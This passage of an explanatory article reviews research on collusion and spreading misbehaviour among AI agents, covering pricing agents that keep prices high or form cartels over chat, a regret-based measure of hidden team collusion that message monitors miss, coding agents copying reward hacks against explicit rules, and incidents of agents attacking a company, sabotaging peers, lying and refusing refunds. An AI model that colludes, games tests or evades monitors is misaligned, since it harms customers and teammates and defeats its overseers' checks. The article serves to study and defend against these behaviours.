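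The three-seller result does not fit this pattern, since more sellers should make collusion harder. The competitive price is usually lower with more sellers, which may partly explain the result, because the same price then looks higher by comparison.

Customers can also pay more when pricing agents don't sustain collusion. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevents sustained coordination, but prices were still 8% above the competitive level when the Q-learner kept learning.

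The way a seller uses a model also matters. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer:

- In the first, a model saw the full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a price in every period. Two such sellers kept their prices high.
- In the second, a model saw a summary of past results and every 25 periods gave a probability for each possible price. A program then drew the prices at random. Two such sellers moved towards the competitive price.

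Comparing these set-ups shows that an authority could not judge a pricing system from the model and the prompt alone. The set-ups differ in several ways at once, so it is unclear which difference is decisive.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, some markets fell into a cycle. One seller posted a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less. Occasionally the first seller cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost, although the sellers had no stable arrangement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

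Other sellers have colluded openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which sellers aimed only to maximise profit and had an optional chat channel. According to the post, models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One seller proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle."

Sellers who all use the same model may not need to communicate or threaten each other to coordinate prices. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) mathematically analyses a case in which two sellers delegate their pricing to one pre-trained model with a built-in bias. Because both sellers share the bias, their prices can move together even though neither responds to the other.

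### Measuring collusion inside a team

Collusion can also occur in a team whose members are supposed to work for the same goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure it in teams of language-model agents that schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients. The team's score is the sum of its members' individual rewards, so the researchers can calculate what any agent would have earned by acting differently.

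An agent's regret is the most it could have earned, given what everyone else did, minus what it did earn. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a group minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose A and B are suspected of colluding in a team of four:

| Agent | Earned | Could have earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 4 |
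| D | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The average regret is 1 for A and B and 3 for C and D, so the coalition advantage is 2. A reader could not tell from the team's total of 29 that C and D had lost more than A and B.

Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5. To compare the two measures, they gave two agents in each team a private channel and tested 19 models. In one condition, the instructions asked everyone to work for the team. In the other, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. The table shows how many models changed, relative to teams without a private channel:

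| Instructions to the pair | Coalition advantage rose | Message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the team | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Judging agents by their messages alone can be misleading. Agents may write a plan to collude and then not carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They may also gain an advantage while their messages look harmless. In one private message, an agent claimed a task that suited it and suggested that its partner avoid duplicating the work. A good teammate might write the same thing, so only the results can show whether others were left with worse tasks. Style may also affect the ratings, since some models with higher ratings wrote longer and less direct messages.

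However, the first row of the table is weak evidence of hidden collusion. Even a tiny rise in the coalition advantage counts, so random variation alone would produce a rise in about half of the models. The ratings had to rise by a whole point to count, which makes the two columns hard to compare. A private channel also gives the pair more chances to exchange useful information, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

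To use the coalition advantage, researchers must also know which agents to suspect. The measure shows who gained, not what anyone intended. In a real team, it may be impossible to calculate what each agent could have earned.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without planning it together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking on programming tasks, where agents cheat by exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score.

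Each task came with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its code pass.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and other code as rejected. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, preregistering the designs and predictions. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in every round, and about four fifths of them ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

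When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate. Team members also received a sentence explaining that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A cleaner comparison varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

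| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore strongly affected all three models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

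Cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

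Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

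Part of that last gap may have another cause, because only the planted cheater was placed at random. If some problems were more tempting than others, agents working on them would be more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours who cheated. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

### Coalition, imitation or inference

These agents did not form a coalition in the usual sense, because they made no agreement and had no gain to share. Each submission passed or failed on its own. About as many agents cheated with a chat message in which the cheater recommended its approach (53 of 84) as without it (54 of 84).

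Imitation explains part of the result. Agents could see in the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Among agents working alone, 4 of 60 cheated. This rose to 12 of 60 when Vaid showed them a cheat as an anonymous piece of code, and attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

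Agents also cheated when they had no cheating to imitate. Many working alone cheated when given just the sentence about acceptance. When agents saw a record of six honest teammates failing, the share that cheated rose from 0% to 14%. So agents seem to have drawn conclusions from how the system graded work.

Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a sign of what is allowed. The agents often cited acceptance in their written reasoning as a reason to cheat. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid also measured activity inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0 corresponds to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating is permitted. The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, though the margins of error overlap.

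Alternatively, agents may learn what will earn a pass while still recognising that it is forbidden. The sentence about acceptance describes the grading and does not change the rule. The line about the audit may have worked as a threat, since it included the fact that the cheater had been penalised. The measurements inside Llama are the most direct evidence that the explanation is permission rather than reward, but Llama is much weaker than most of the other models.

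Marking an earlier cheat as accepted made further cheating harder to stop. When an honest teammate warned the others in the chat, 82% of agents still cheated if the record showed the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests.

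### Does training in cooperation also train collusion?

In August 2026, the evaluation group METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated without permission in an attack on another company. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction was part of the cause.

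Training for teamwork rewards agents for sharing information, following the group's plan and putting the group's goals before their own. These habits are just as useful to a group doing something the agents' owners would forbid. Anderson adds that agents trained to communicate under a tight limit on message length may develop a shorthand that people find hard to monitor.

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on one system checking or challenging another, as Hammond and colleagues point out, and the check may fail if the two cooperate. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different family of models than the agents they watch, because copies of one model are likely to fail in the same way. In pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, a different algorithm disrupted coordination but a smaller language model did not, which offers some indirect support for this recommendation.

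Anderson replies that developers should not treat collusion as the only danger. Training agents to compete can make them exploit or fight one another. In one Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a codebase but had conflicting instructions tried to shut each other down and sabotaged each other's work. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions to a team may teach them to exaggerate those contributions or hide useful work from teammates.

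Competitive training does not prevent collusion. Anderson describes Claude agents that ran rival businesses in the Vending Bench Arena simulation, where they lied, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training. The Q-learning sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues also colluded, even though they were trained only on their own profits. Avoiding cooperative training would therefore not be enough to prevent collusion, although cooperative training could still make it more likely.

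The conditions that support cooperation also support collusion, so designers have to decide case by case whether to strengthen or weaken them. Keppo and colleagues relate their result on unequal data to the US Justice Department's case against information sharing between competitors through RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. Landlords find it harder to punish a rent cut when they cannot see one another's rents, and fishing crews likewise find it harder to punish overfishing when they cannot see one another's catches.
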